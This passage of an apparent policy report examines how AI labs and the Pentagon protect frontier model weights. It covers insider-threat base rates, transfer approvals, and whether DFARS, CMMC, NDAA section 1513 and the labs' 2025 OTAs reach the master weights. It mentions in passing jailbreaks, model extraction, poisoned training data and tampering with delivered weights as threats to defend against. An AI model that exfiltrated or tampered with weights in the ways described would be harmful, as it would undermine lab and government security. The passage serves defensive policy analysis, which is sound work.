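| Teixeira, Air National Guard | Classified intelligence | Documents spread online | Full report by supervisors, autumn 2022 |

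The theft cases are better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail, because they are not a representative sample. The public rarely hears about thieves whom a program stopped early or thefts that nobody noticed. Vetting may also have kept some would-be thieves from applying.

### Why most alarms would be false

A lab might respond by looking harder for suspicious people. Suppose 5 of the 5,000 employees at the invented lab intend to steal from it. The lab buys software that scores everyone's behavior and flags 90% of the malicious employees, along with 5% of the others.

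| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |
| Flagged | 4.5 | about 250 | about 254 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 4,745 | about 4,746 |

Only about 1.8% of flagged employees (4.5 out of about 254) would be malicious, even though the software detects 90% of malicious employees. Innocent employees outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

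For half its flags to be correct, the lab would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%. Few measures of human behavior are that precise. People work late, download many files before a deadline, travel to see relatives and grow unhappy with their managers, and almost none of them are spies.

A second check, using separate evidence but with the same accuracy, would narrow the flagged group to about 4 malicious employees and 12 innocent ones, so about a quarter of the remaining suspicions would be correct. But investigators would have to examine some 250 people, and the second check might repeat the errors of the first. For example, an engineer with family in China could trigger both checks for the same innocent reason.

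Running the software every month would make the problem worse. If each month's errors were independent, about 46% of the innocent staff, or 2,300 people, would be falsely flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer people would come under suspicion, but each would have a much worse experience. At a lab that relies on foreign researchers, those researchers could easily make up a large share of the people flagged repeatedly.

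These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody knows how many employees of a real lab intend to steal from it. Even if the number were 50 instead of 5, only about 15% of the flags would be correct.

### Guarding the weights before suspecting people

A lab can avoid much of this problem by monitoring its weights. It then only has to check whether someone approved a particular copy, rather than guess what an employee intends, as the software in the example must.

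Suppose the lab's staff make 1,000 legitimate bulk transfers of weights a year, and each one needs a second person's approval in advance. If people forget to record the approval 2% of the time, the system would stop 20 legitimate transfers a year. One attempted theft would bring the total to 21 alarms, of which only about 5% would be real. That proportion is not much better, but the lab would have 21 alarms instead of 254, and it could settle most of them by calling the approver, without looking into anyone's debts or relatives. The system also blocks each transfer until someone approves it, so the thief would not have the weights while investigators worked.

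A model's size also makes its weights harder to steal. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the lab lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the cluster that holds them, a thief would need 200 days to copy them over the network. The lab would need a looser limit on the servers that answer customers' questions and would have to control disks and other portable storage separately.

Two people can conspire, and an intruder might take over both accounts. The lab should therefore make approvers use separate devices and prevent the engineers who request transfers from controlling the approval system. It also has to apply the same limits to AI agents, which may have access to the same files as the employees they work for.

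Documents and conversations are harder to protect because they are small. Ding's 2,000 pages would fit easily under any practical limit on data transfers. To protect training methods, the lab has to rely on dividing up access by project, blocking uploads to personal accounts, and searching its meeting rooms. It could also require investigators to check an employee's earlier uploads before closing a case, even if they accept his explanation for the odd upload that prompted it. At Google, that might have exposed Ding before he resigned.

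Information about people is still useful once there is something specific to investigate. If the system blocks an unapproved copy, a recent undisclosed trip or a job offer from a competitor may help explain it. Reports from colleagues also help, since Teixeira's colleagues noticed his behavior long before it showed up in any database. People are more likely to speak up if a report leads to a quiet check of the logs rather than an immediate suspension.

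The main drawback is lost speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. This objection is strongest for code and research notes, which hundreds of people may need every day and which often lead to new ideas when they circulate freely. It is weaker for model weights, because most researchers can use a model without being able to copy it. A lab could first restrict bulk copying of weights, with little disruption to most staff, and then decide project by project how much research to close off.

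## Writing security into a defense procurement contract

A defense contract could require a lab to limit bulk copying of its weights. The standard clauses don't require this because they protect the government's information, not the company's own secrets. An other transaction agreement can omit even these clauses. Congress ordered a different kind of rule in section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which mentions model weights, but the Department of Defense had apparently not published one by early December 2026.

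### What the standard clauses cover

The least demanding security clause, 52.204-21, appears in most contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchasing across the government, requires contracting officers to include it whenever a contractor's or subcontractor's systems may store or transmit federal contract information. This term covers nonpublic information that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract for a product or service. An unpublished delivery schedule would qualify, but the details needed to process a payment would not.

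The clause lists 15 precautions, such as restricting access to authorized users, controlling who can physically reach the computers, and guarding against malicious code. According to the legal blog MSLaw, the clause became FAR 52.240-93 in a recent rewrite of the regulation, and contractors should expect the same 15 requirements. If the Department pays a lab to adapt a model, the adapted weights may count as federal contract information because the lab generated them for the government, but the original weights would not.

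A stricter clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, protects "covered defense information", which is roughly the controlled unclassified information (CUI) that a company handles for a defense contract. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July instruction to contracting officers, gives the current definitions. Covered defense information includes restricted technical information with a military or space application, which can include source code and executable code. The contractor must report cyber incidents and protect every unclassified system that holds this information, which in practice means meeting the 110 requirements in Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171.

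A model adapted for a weapons program, including its weights, could therefore fall under this clause if the Department restricted its release, but the general-purpose model it was built from normally would not. If a lab gives the Department a copy of its commercial weights, the Department may have to treat that copy as CUI because it contains a company's trade secrets, even though the same weights on the lab's servers remain outside the definition.

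CMMC checks whether contractors meet these requirements. Level 1 corresponds to the 15 basic precautions and Level 2 to NIST SP 800-171. Level 3 adds tougher controls and an assessment by government staff. When a solicitation specifies a level, the contracting officer may award the contract only to a company with a current status at that level. A Level 1 status lasts one year, and a final Level 2 or 3 status lasts three years. A company official affirms continued compliance every year. A company can also win a contract with a conditional Level 2 or 3 status, which lasts up to 180 days.

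Each CMMC assessment covers a particular information system and has its own 10-character identifier. A lab could have Level 2 status for a small network that handles CUI but no status for the cluster where it trains its models.

The two clauses and CMMC apply to commercial products and services but exempt purchases made up entirely of commercially available off-the-shelf items. These are items that a company sells to the public in substantial quantities and offers to the government without modification. A lab's flagship model is more likely to count as off-the-shelf than a version adapted for the Department, although the flagship may be the better target for a thief. The legal definition refers to items of supply, so lawyers could argue over whether it includes a subscription to a model that runs on the lab's own servers. A contracting officer who wants the clauses to apply should say so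 in the contract.

Cloud services are subject to additional rules, which remain in force according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). A contractor that stores covered defense information with an outside cloud company must choose one whose security is at least equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, the middle level of the government's cloud approval program. A company that sells cloud services to the Department normally needs an authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency at the "impact level" that suits the data. Level 4 is for CUI, Level 5 for more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 for information up to Secret. The cloud clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, also covers commercial services and has no off-the-shelf exemption, so it may apply to a hosted model that the other clauses don't cover.

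Contracting officers use the most demanding standard clause, traditionally numbered FAR 52.204-2, when a contract may require access to classified information. It binds the contractor to the NISPOM rule and requires the contractor to impose the same terms on subcontractors who need access. A commercial supplier is not exempt if its staff will see classified information, but a lab may never come under the clause if it leaves others to run the classified copy of its model.

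### The pause in CMMC

The Department began phasing in CMMC on November 10, 2025. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), the first phase required companies to assess themselves at Level 1 or 2. Outside certification at Level 2 was to begin on November 10, 2026, followed by Level 3 requirements in 2027 and full implementation in 2028.

On July 13, 2026, the Department suspended everything after the first phase. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026) explains that program managers may now require only self-assessments, and that contracting officers must remove stricter CMMC requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that a September 3 memo made the suspension binding on contracting officers.

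The Department acted because small suppliers complained about the cost. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment. A frontier lab with a defense award of up to $200 million would spend 0.1% of the maximum value at that price, or 1% if the assessment cost 10 times as much. But the pause applies to companies of every size, so a program manager cannot require a Level 3 assessment from OpenAI or Google.

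According to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026), program managers may still require additional protections consistent with law and regulation, and the Department will continue some of its own assessments under NIST SP 800-171. A manager could therefore write specific controls on model weights into a contract and have the government inspect them, without using CMMC.

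The pause has outlasted the 60-day review that was supposed to resolve it. On September 9, the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said her staff were processing more than 1,100 responses from industry. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), she wants a more dynamic program that relies less on point-in-time assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. The second phase was still paused when a House subcommittee held a hearing on November 18.

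A witness at that hearing said the task force had found that clearer marking of CUI could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. It would help machine shops that now protect whole sets of drawings because a few pages are sensitive. It would not protect a lab's commercial weights. With fewer documents marked as CUI, a lab could confine its defense work to an even smaller network and leave more of its systems outside the rules.

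### One model in four places

Suppose the invented lab trains a model with its own money and sells access to the public. The Department buys a version adapted for military planning, runs it in a government cloud, and puts a copy on a Secret network. The lab's model now exists in four places, with nearly the same weights in each.

| Place | Clauses that may apply | Do they protect the weights? |
|---|---|---|
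| Training cluster | None, unless the lab puts government information there | No |
| Commercial service | Basic safeguarding, DFARS 252.204-7012 and CMMC, unless the purchase is entirely off the shelf; the cloud clause if the Department buys a cloud service | Only on servers that also handle government information |
| Government cloud | Cloud authorization, plus DFARS 252.204-7012 and CMMC for contractor systems that handle CUI | Yes, as part of an approved system |
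| Classified network | The classified-contract clause if a contractor runs it; the government's own rules if an agency does | Yes |

A thief needs only one of these copies. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 10% at the training cluster, 5% at the commercial service, 1% in the government cloud and 0.1% on the classified network. If the four risks are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one copy is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.999), or about 15.4%. Halving the risk in both government environments would reduce this total only to 15.0%, while halving the risk at the training cluster alone would reduce it to 10.7%.

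The percentages are invented, and the risks would not be fully independent, because an attacker might move from one system to another. But the government copies would probably be the best guarded, and if so, securing them further would have little effect on the overall risk of theft.

An intruder in the training cluster could also sabotage the model. The lab sends each new version from the cluster to the government cloud and the classified network. If the intruder alters the weights before delivery, those systems will run the altered model unless someone notices the change first.

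### What section 1513 requires

According to the text published by AGORA, section 1513 covers the AI systems the Department acquires, along with the components used to develop and deploy them. The definition lists source code, model weights, training methods and algorithms, training data, and software used to evaluate whether the system can be trusted.

The framework must address theft, tampering, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It must also address insider threats, but on that subject the statute mentions only the Department's own workforce. The lab employees who can copy the weights would come under the framework only if the Department included them in its measures against theft.

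Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy. The Department must prioritize the most capable systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. The strictest tier, for contractors that handle these systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for classified, intelligence and military work.

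The word "similar" gives the Department much discretion, because national security systems range from unclassified networks to Top Secret ones. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, so the strictest tier might approach SL5 or fall well short of it, depending on how ambitious the Department is. The statute also states a preference for requirements designed for all the Department's software, although it allows parts written specifically for highly capable AI. General software rules might omit a daily limit on how much data can leave a cluster, which is much more useful for protecting weights than ordinary programs.

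The Department must amend the DFARS or take "other similar action" to make the framework binding. The resulting duties would apply under a contract "or other agreement" with the Department, wording broad enough to include other transaction agreements. A cloud company that hosts a lab's model could have its own duties.

Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, written before the July suspension, took the statute's link to CMMC as a sign that the program would survive and grow to include AI. However, CMMC is an awkward base for AI controls because it applies to systems that hold federal contract information or CUI. Unless the Department changed that trigger, a training cluster with neither kind of information would still be exempt. A strict AI standard would also need outside or government assessments, and the Department has just suspended the CMMC levels that provide them.

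The statute limits what the Department can demand. Requirements must, where practicable, be narrowly tailored to the technology a company handles and to whether the company develops, deploys, stores or hosts it. The Department must consider the drawbacks for itself and for American technological leadership, and specifically weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security benefits. A lab could use this provision to oppose almost any measure that inconveniences its researchers. The Department could reply that a rival's theft of the weights would damage American leadership far more than delays to a few experiments.

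### What the Pentagon has issued

The framework has no deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the Department only had to give Congress a status update by June 16, 2026. The framework must include a plan with timelines, but no dates apply until the Department sets them. CMMC took almost six years from the fiscal 2020 defense act to its first phase. At the same pace, AI security rules would reach contracts in late 2031.

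No framework, implementation plan or proposed DFARS rule under section 1513 appears to be public. The status update was for the congressional defense committees, so the Department may have delivered it without announcing it. Labs and their cloud suppliers can prepare for the threats the statute lists, but they can't yet know which controls a contract will require.

Section 1512 of the same act sets firmer dates. It gave the Department until June 16, 2026, to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity of the AI it uses, according to U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address tampering with models, data leaks, jailbreaks and "model extraction", in which an attacker reconstructs a model, often by sending it many queries. The Department also had to review its practices and report to Congress by August 31. About three weeks before that deadline, Washington Examiner's *The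 Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still owed, and no public version appears to have come out since. Section 1512 governs the Department's own conduct, so it would affect a lab only if officials wrote parts of the policy into contracts.

Contract drafters could also draw on two other provisions. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* describes section 6601, which requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states and share it with companies. Labs could ignore this guidance unless a contract made it binding. Section 1533 calls for a Department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements, by June 2027.

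The Department has issued other contract language for AI. In October 2026, it published standard terms to carry out President Trump's policy on "unbiased" AI, ten months after the White House budget office told agencies to include that policy in their purchases. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a contractor would have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. The guidance treats compliance as a material contract term. It covers the truthfulness and neutrality of model outputs, but the same approach could work for protecting model weights.

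The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, also issued a clause for language models on September 28. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when government data will go into a model or come out of it. Contractors must give notice of model changes and pass some of their duties on to suppliers. These terms are useful for a customer, but a defense contract that copied them would again protect the government's data but not the lab's master copy.

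### Whether the framework reaches the master copy

The hardest question about section 1513 concerns the weights a lab keeps. In the example, the Department has bought an adapted model, and the original remains on the lab's training cluster.

A lab could argue that the Department has acquired only the adapted version. The framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the Department from using AI, and the list of topics refers to the security of AI systems "of the Department of Defense". Requirements should also be narrowly tailored. If the Department only pays for access to a model on the lab's servers, the lab could argue that the Department has bought a service and acquired no system. Under this interpretation, the lab could comply fully and still keep the original weights on an ordinary commercial network.

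The definition supports a broader interpretation because it includes "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle" of an acquired system. The lab used the original weights to make the adapted model, so they fit that description. The definition also lists training methods and data, which labs do not normally give customers. Congress would have had little reason to name them if it cared only about what the Department receives.

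The threats in the statute are also a reason to protect more than the copy delivered to the Department. An attacker would poison training data before the model reaches the Department, so guarding only the delivered copy would come too late. Theft of the original weights would endanger the Department as a user, because an adversary could test them privately, for as long as it liked, for inputs that make the military version fail.

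The broader interpretation fits the text better, at least for the weights and methods behind a model that the Department has bought. But the definition mainly sets the limit on what the Department may require. The provisions on tailoring and cost would let officials require strict protection for the delivered copy and very little for the original. Officials could also decide that buying access to a hosted model does not count as acquiring it. Labs should therefore focus more on the eventual DFARS wording than on the statutory definition.

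Neither interpretation directly covers a model that the Department has not acquired, but the broader one might partly protect such a model because labs reuse training methods. If the Department required a lab to protect the methods behind a purchased model, the lab would presumably have to protect them while using them to train its next model.

### Choices for a contract drafter

The parties can agree on specific terms now, without waiting for the framework. The most important term defines what the lab must protect. One workable definition would cover every complete copy of the weights of the purchased model, and of any model the lab derived it from, wherever the lab or its suppliers store the copy. The definition could also include training methods, but these are spread across code, documents and employees' memories, so a breach would be much harder to prove.

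The contract also has to bind the company that holds the weights. If a lab's government subsidiary signs it, the parent should sign too, or guarantee that it will meet the security terms. The lab's contracts with data centers and other suppliers need matching security terms.

A bill introduced on September 29 takes a company-wide approach. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover contractors with at least $100 million in defense AI contracts that spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that did. They would have to report their measures against theft of model weights with every bid and recertify them at least every 90 days. The bill would keep the Department informed about a lab's security but would not set a minimum level. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes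 it first, but a contract could include a similar duty.

Specific controls are easier to check than a promise of strong security. A contract could cap the number of people with access to the raw weights, require a second person's approval for bulk copies, and limit how much data can leave the training cluster each day. But fixed controls go out of date. The Defense Department still enforces Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, although NIST published Revision 3 in 2024. A contract could require the lab to adopt new NSA guidance within a set period and specify who pays if the change is expensive.

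Someone then has to inspect the controls. A self-assessment costs little, but the assessors work for the company that wants the contract. Government inspectors are more independent, and some have seen how foreign intelligence services operate, but the Department would need enough inspectors who understand AI clusters. The lab and the Department could also agree on an outside assessor, as long as the contract did not present this as a suspended CMMC requirement. Continuous measurements, such as a monthly count of people with access, would suit Davies's preference for fewer one-time checks.

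Strict terms may lead the lab to turn down the Department or charge it more. The lab would have to apply them to systems that serve millions of other customers, and it might reasonably object to one buyer dictating how those systems work. The contract could first cover the places where the lab stores complete copies of the weights, and allow more time for the commercial servers. Those servers also hold complete copies while they run the model, so a permanent exemption would leave many copies outside the security terms.

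Several common features of contracts would leave the weights exposed:

| Feature of the contract | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| It protects only "government data" or CUI | A thief could take the commercial weights without touching either |
| It binds only a subsidiary | The parent could keep the original weights under weaker protection |
| It requires "commercially reasonable" security | The lab's current practice might already qualify, however weak |
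| It requires a CMMC status for the contract's systems | The training cluster might not be one of them |
| It refers to a future section 1513 framework | The lab would have no new duty until the Department issued one |
| Its security terms end with the contract | The weights could still be valuable to a foreign state |

A drafter can test any proposed clause by imagining that a thief copies the original weights from the training cluster, where any engineer could download them, and takes no government information. If the contract allowed the lab to give every engineer that access, the clause does not protect the model.

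## Other transaction agreements and the clauses they can leave out

The Department of Defense made its 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through other transaction agreements (OTAs), which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), rather than through ordinary procurement contracts. The standard security clauses bind a lab under an OTA only if the two sides include them. The two sides can also add protection for model weights that no standard clause provides. A lab's security duties therefore depend heavily on what the Department's official asks for and what the lab will accept.

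### What counts as a prototype, and who qualifies

Section 4021 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Department make research agreements that are neither contracts nor grants. Section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, extends this power to prototypes. The labs' awards were prototype agreements.

The law defines a prototype project broadly. It can be a proof of concept, a pilot, a new military use of commercial technology, agile software development, or work that demonstrates whether something is useful in operations. The project must also be directly relevant to making the Department's personnel more effective or to improving its systems. Adapting a commercial model to help officers plan logistics would easily qualify.

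The project must then meet one of four conditions:

- at least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement

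A company is "nontraditional" if it has gone at least a year without a defense contract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards. Large companies that already work with the Pentagon can qualify. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit of how the Department uses this authority, classes Microsoft as nontraditional, although the company received $1.7 billion through OTAs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Most frontier labs can easily qualify as nontraditional.

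Larger agreements need approval from more senior officials. If the Department expects a prototype agreement to cost more than $100 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that an OTA is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must make that finding, and the Department must notify Congress 30 days in advance. The labs' four agreements each have a ceiling of $200 million, so none is large enough to require advance notice, although the ceilings total $800 million. Neither official has to make a finding about security.

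In an ordinary purchase, the contracting officer starts with mandatory clauses and needs a legal reason to omit one. GAO describes an OTA as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". The Department's negotiator, called an agreements officer, has to decide which protections the government needs and persuade the company to accept them.

### From prototype to production without new competition

A successful prototype can lead directly to a much larger award. The Department may give the participants follow-on production work without holding a new competition if it chose them competitively and they successfully completed the prototype. It can do so even if the original request for proposals did not mention production. The statute doesn't define success, and the Department decides whether the prototype succeeded.

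The follow-on award can be an ordinary contract, which brings back the standard clauses, or another OTA, which again includes only the clauses the parties negotiate. GAO examined 18 weapons programs that began with prototype OTAs and found that 10 had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts for production. Officials told GAO they valued the protections those contracts include by default.

An AI model may not follow that path. GAO found that the Department typically used production OTAs for software, information technology and adapted commercial products, and a lab's model is closer to these than a missile is. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense told the Department to use OTAs by default for programs on its software acquisition pathway. A model could therefore go from a trial to daily military use without coming under the standard security clauses.

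Under Section 4022, an agreement can also let the Department give a prototype to another contractor as government-furnished equipment. If the prototype included model weights, that contractor would then hold a copy. The lab's promises would not bind the contractor, so the Department would need security terms with it as well.

### Which duties survive

An OTA cannot exempt a lab from laws that apply to it anyway. A cleared company signs a separate security agreement with the government, so it remains subject to the NISPOM rule regardless of the OTA's terms. But most duties in ordinary defense contracts come from clauses that an OTA may omit.

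| Duty | Does it apply if the OTA says nothing? | What the parties can negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting classified information | Yes | Whether the lab receives any, and where it may keep it |
| Export controls | Yes | Which side handles licenses |
| Criminal law on espionage, trade-secret theft and false statements | Yes | Nothing |
| Federal procurement ethics rules | Yes, because section 4022 applies them | Nothing |
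| GAO's access to records | No, but the law usually requires a clause if payments will exceed $5 million | Broader access |
| Controls on CUI | No | Which controls, and on which systems |
| CMMC status | No | Whether to require one, and for which systems |
| Reporting cyber incidents | No, though Department rules tell officials to include it when covered defense information will be on the company's systems | What the lab must report, and how quickly |
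| Inspections by the Department | No, except under the rules for classified work | Who inspects, how often, and what they may see |
| Passing terms on to subcontractors | No, although classified and export rules bind them directly | Which suppliers, and which terms |
| Protecting the lab's own model weights | No | Everything |

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is easy to overlook because the duty to protect it falls on agencies, and a company usually takes on that duty through an agreement with the agency. If an official shares sensitive files under an OTA that does not mention CUI, the lab may not have promised to store them in any particular way.

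GAO's access to records is also limited. The law exempts a company that has not given any government body audit access under another agreement in the previous year. The head of the contracting office can waive the access clause after notifying Congress and GAO, and the right of access ends three years after the final payment. The clause covers only records, so it would not let an auditor test the servers where a lab keeps its weights.

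### The awards of June and July 2025

OpenAI received the first award on June 16, 2025, the day it launched its OpenAI for Government program. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced the other three on July 14. CDAO (2025) said that each lab's award had a ceiling of $200 million and that the labs would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself.

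The Department's contract notices identify all four awards as fixed-amount prototype OTAs.

| Company that signed | Lab | Announced | Ceiling | Committed at signing | Recorded end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Public Sector LLC | OpenAI | June 16 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | June 2027 |
| Anthropic PBC | Anthropic | July 14 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 2027 |
| Google Public Sector LLC | Google | July 14 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 2027 |
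| AIQ Phase LLC | xAI (probably) | July 14 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 2027 |

The July 14 notice on the Department of War website names AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, while CDAO's release of the same day names xAI. xAI therefore almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase.

The Department committed just under $8 million in total at signing, or 1% of the combined ceilings. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, shows that by March 31, 2026, the Department had extended the agreement by a year, but the recorded value had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* records a smaller OTA with OpenAI from October 2025, in which U.S. Cyber Command committed more money, $3.5 million, for "AI platform training".

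These sums affect how much security the Department can expect to buy. Even the small supplier's quote for CMMC Level 2, just under $200,000, would be about 10% of the initial commitment to a lab. The prospect of later awards gives the Department more bargaining power than the money it had committed.

An official who counted only the small amount of committed money might also conclude that no audit clause was necessary, even though the $200 million ceiling is well above the $5 million at which the law calls for GAO access.

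The notices describe every lab's work in the same general terms, as prototypes of frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains". According to federal records, the Department competed the awards. Only competitively chosen participants can receive production work without another competition. Senator Warren's office (2025) questioned the choice of xAI, citing a former Pentagon contracting official who said its award "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. If the Department did not choose xAI competitively, it would have a weaker legal basis for giving the company a follow-on award directly.

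Anthropic signed in its own name, so any security promise in its agreement binds the main company. OpenAI and Google signed through subsidiaries, so their agreements may not bind the parent companies, which hold the original weights.

### What the released agreements contain

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents are heavily redacted, but they show that the labs agreed to do much more than supply software.

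All four agreements provide for an exchange of information. The Department may give the labs data for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs brief the Department on how their models perform and how the technology is likely to develop. Their staff join military exercises and forecast the risks of future models. Google also agreed to brief officials on adversaries' AI techniques, in classified and unclassified settings.

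The labs may therefore hold military information that a spy would want, in addition to their weights. A briefing on how the Department plans to use AI could well be CUI, and the lab would need clear instructions on how to store it. Senator Warren's office saw no sign that xAI's agreement limited how Elon Musk could use national security data, but the public record does not establish whether it did.

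A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement covers the use of its models on classified networks and allows OpenAI engineers to work alongside military users, including at combatant commands. The government redacted an entire section called "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the difference may not mean much.

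Neither the published notices nor the passages The Intercept describes require a lab to protect its own model weights, though the redacted parts could. The U.S. Code also exempts some of the information companies submit for these agreements from compulsory public release for five years, which makes it even harder for outsiders to check.

Even the text of an agreement can be in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one released version called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. That dispute was about model behavior, but the same confusion over a security term would leave an inspector unsure what the lab had promised.

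### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

Anthropic had reached classified systems before the other labs by integrating its technology with that of Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). This arrangement was separate from Anthropic's own $200 million agreement, so security terms in that agreement might not have covered the copy of its model used through Palantir.

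On May 1, 2026, the Department announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists them:

- Amazon Web Services
- Google
- Microsoft
- Nvidia
- OpenAI
- Reflection AI, a startup
- SpaceX, which had acquired xAI

Counts of the agreements differ. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) counted six new agreements and added Google, whose deal had become public earlier that week. The White House's June fact sheet gives eight, but the May 1 reports do not name an eighth company. Anthropic was not included because of its dispute with the Department over military use.

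What kind of legal agreement the companies signed is unclear. SiliconANGLE calls the deals procurement contracts, while Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, calls them agreements. OpenAI's February terms for classified networks were an amendment to its 2025 OTA, and the Department may have done the same for Google and xAI. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Reflection AI were not part of the 2025 awards, so they must have signed new agreements or changed other existing ones.

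An ordinary contract would include the standard clause on classified work, but an OTA might not. Either way, the NISPOM rule would apply to any company that received classified information. Neither kind of agreement would automatically protect the original weights.

The conditions that the companies and the Department have discussed in public mostly concern how the models may be used. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's February agreement reflected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. The Intercept concluded that the wording still allowed any use the government considered legal, which OpenAI disputes. The reports on the May agreements describe wider access, including through the Department's internal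 AI portal, GenAI.mil, but give no terms on protecting model weights.

OpenAI's February agreement also shows how quickly the parties can change an agreement when they want to. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3, four days after the amendment's date, that OpenAI and the Department had agreed to add protections against surveillance but had not yet signed the new language. They acted after a public backlash. Weak protection of model weights is unlikely to provoke a backlash, because the public can't see the terms and may not learn of a theft.

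### What auditors have found

GAO's 2025 audit found that the Department's annual spending commitments through OTAs had grown from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The Department did not know how many of its prototypes had led to production.

The Department's data on OTAs were often wrong. For fiscal year 2023, it told Congress about 48 ordinary production contracts that had grown out of prototype OTAs. GAO found that only seven were ordinary contracts and that most of the others were OTAs. The Department makes many awards through consortia, which are groups of companies with a single manager. In 395 (16%) of the 2,431 consortium records that GAO examined, the Department had listed the manager as doing the work instead of the company that did it. According to GAO, earlier audits by the Department's inspector general had also found that poor data limited what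 the Department knew about its use of OTAs.

An official who doesn't know which company is doing the work cannot check that company's security. This problem is less serious for the four labs, which signed directly, than for a lab that supplies a model through a consortium or another contractor.

GAO also found a shortage of experienced staff. One part of the Department had turned down requests for production OTAs because it had too few qualified agreements officers. Officials warned that less experienced staff could struggle with OTAs, which have fewer built-in safeguards. Some agreements let the company withdraw without the government's consent. A lab with such a right could end its security duties by withdrawing, unless the agreement required those duties to continue.

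GAO's examples include the computer system that supports background investigations across the government. The Department awarded a prototype OTA for it in 2018, and DCSA planned to have it fully running in 2019. After several delays, DCSA awarded a production OTA in 2021 and had committed $324 million by April 2025. GAO found that the agency lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate, a problem that can arise under any kind of contract.

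The audit is only indirect evidence about the labs. The 18 programs GAO sampled were for missiles, artillery, air defense and satellites, and the auditors looked mainly at cost, data and the move to production. They did not test whether companies had protected sensitive information. The Department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to track production contracts properly and to identify the companies working through consortia. Congress would not learn from either one which OTAs contain security terms.

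### Whether flexibility helps or harms security

The usual argument for OTAs is that innovative companies would otherwise avoid defense work. Companies new to this work have told GAO that government-specific terms are complex and expensive. They also worry about losing control of their intellectual property and about how long an award takes. One official said companies needed three to six months to submit proposals for an ordinary contract, but one to two months for an OTA.

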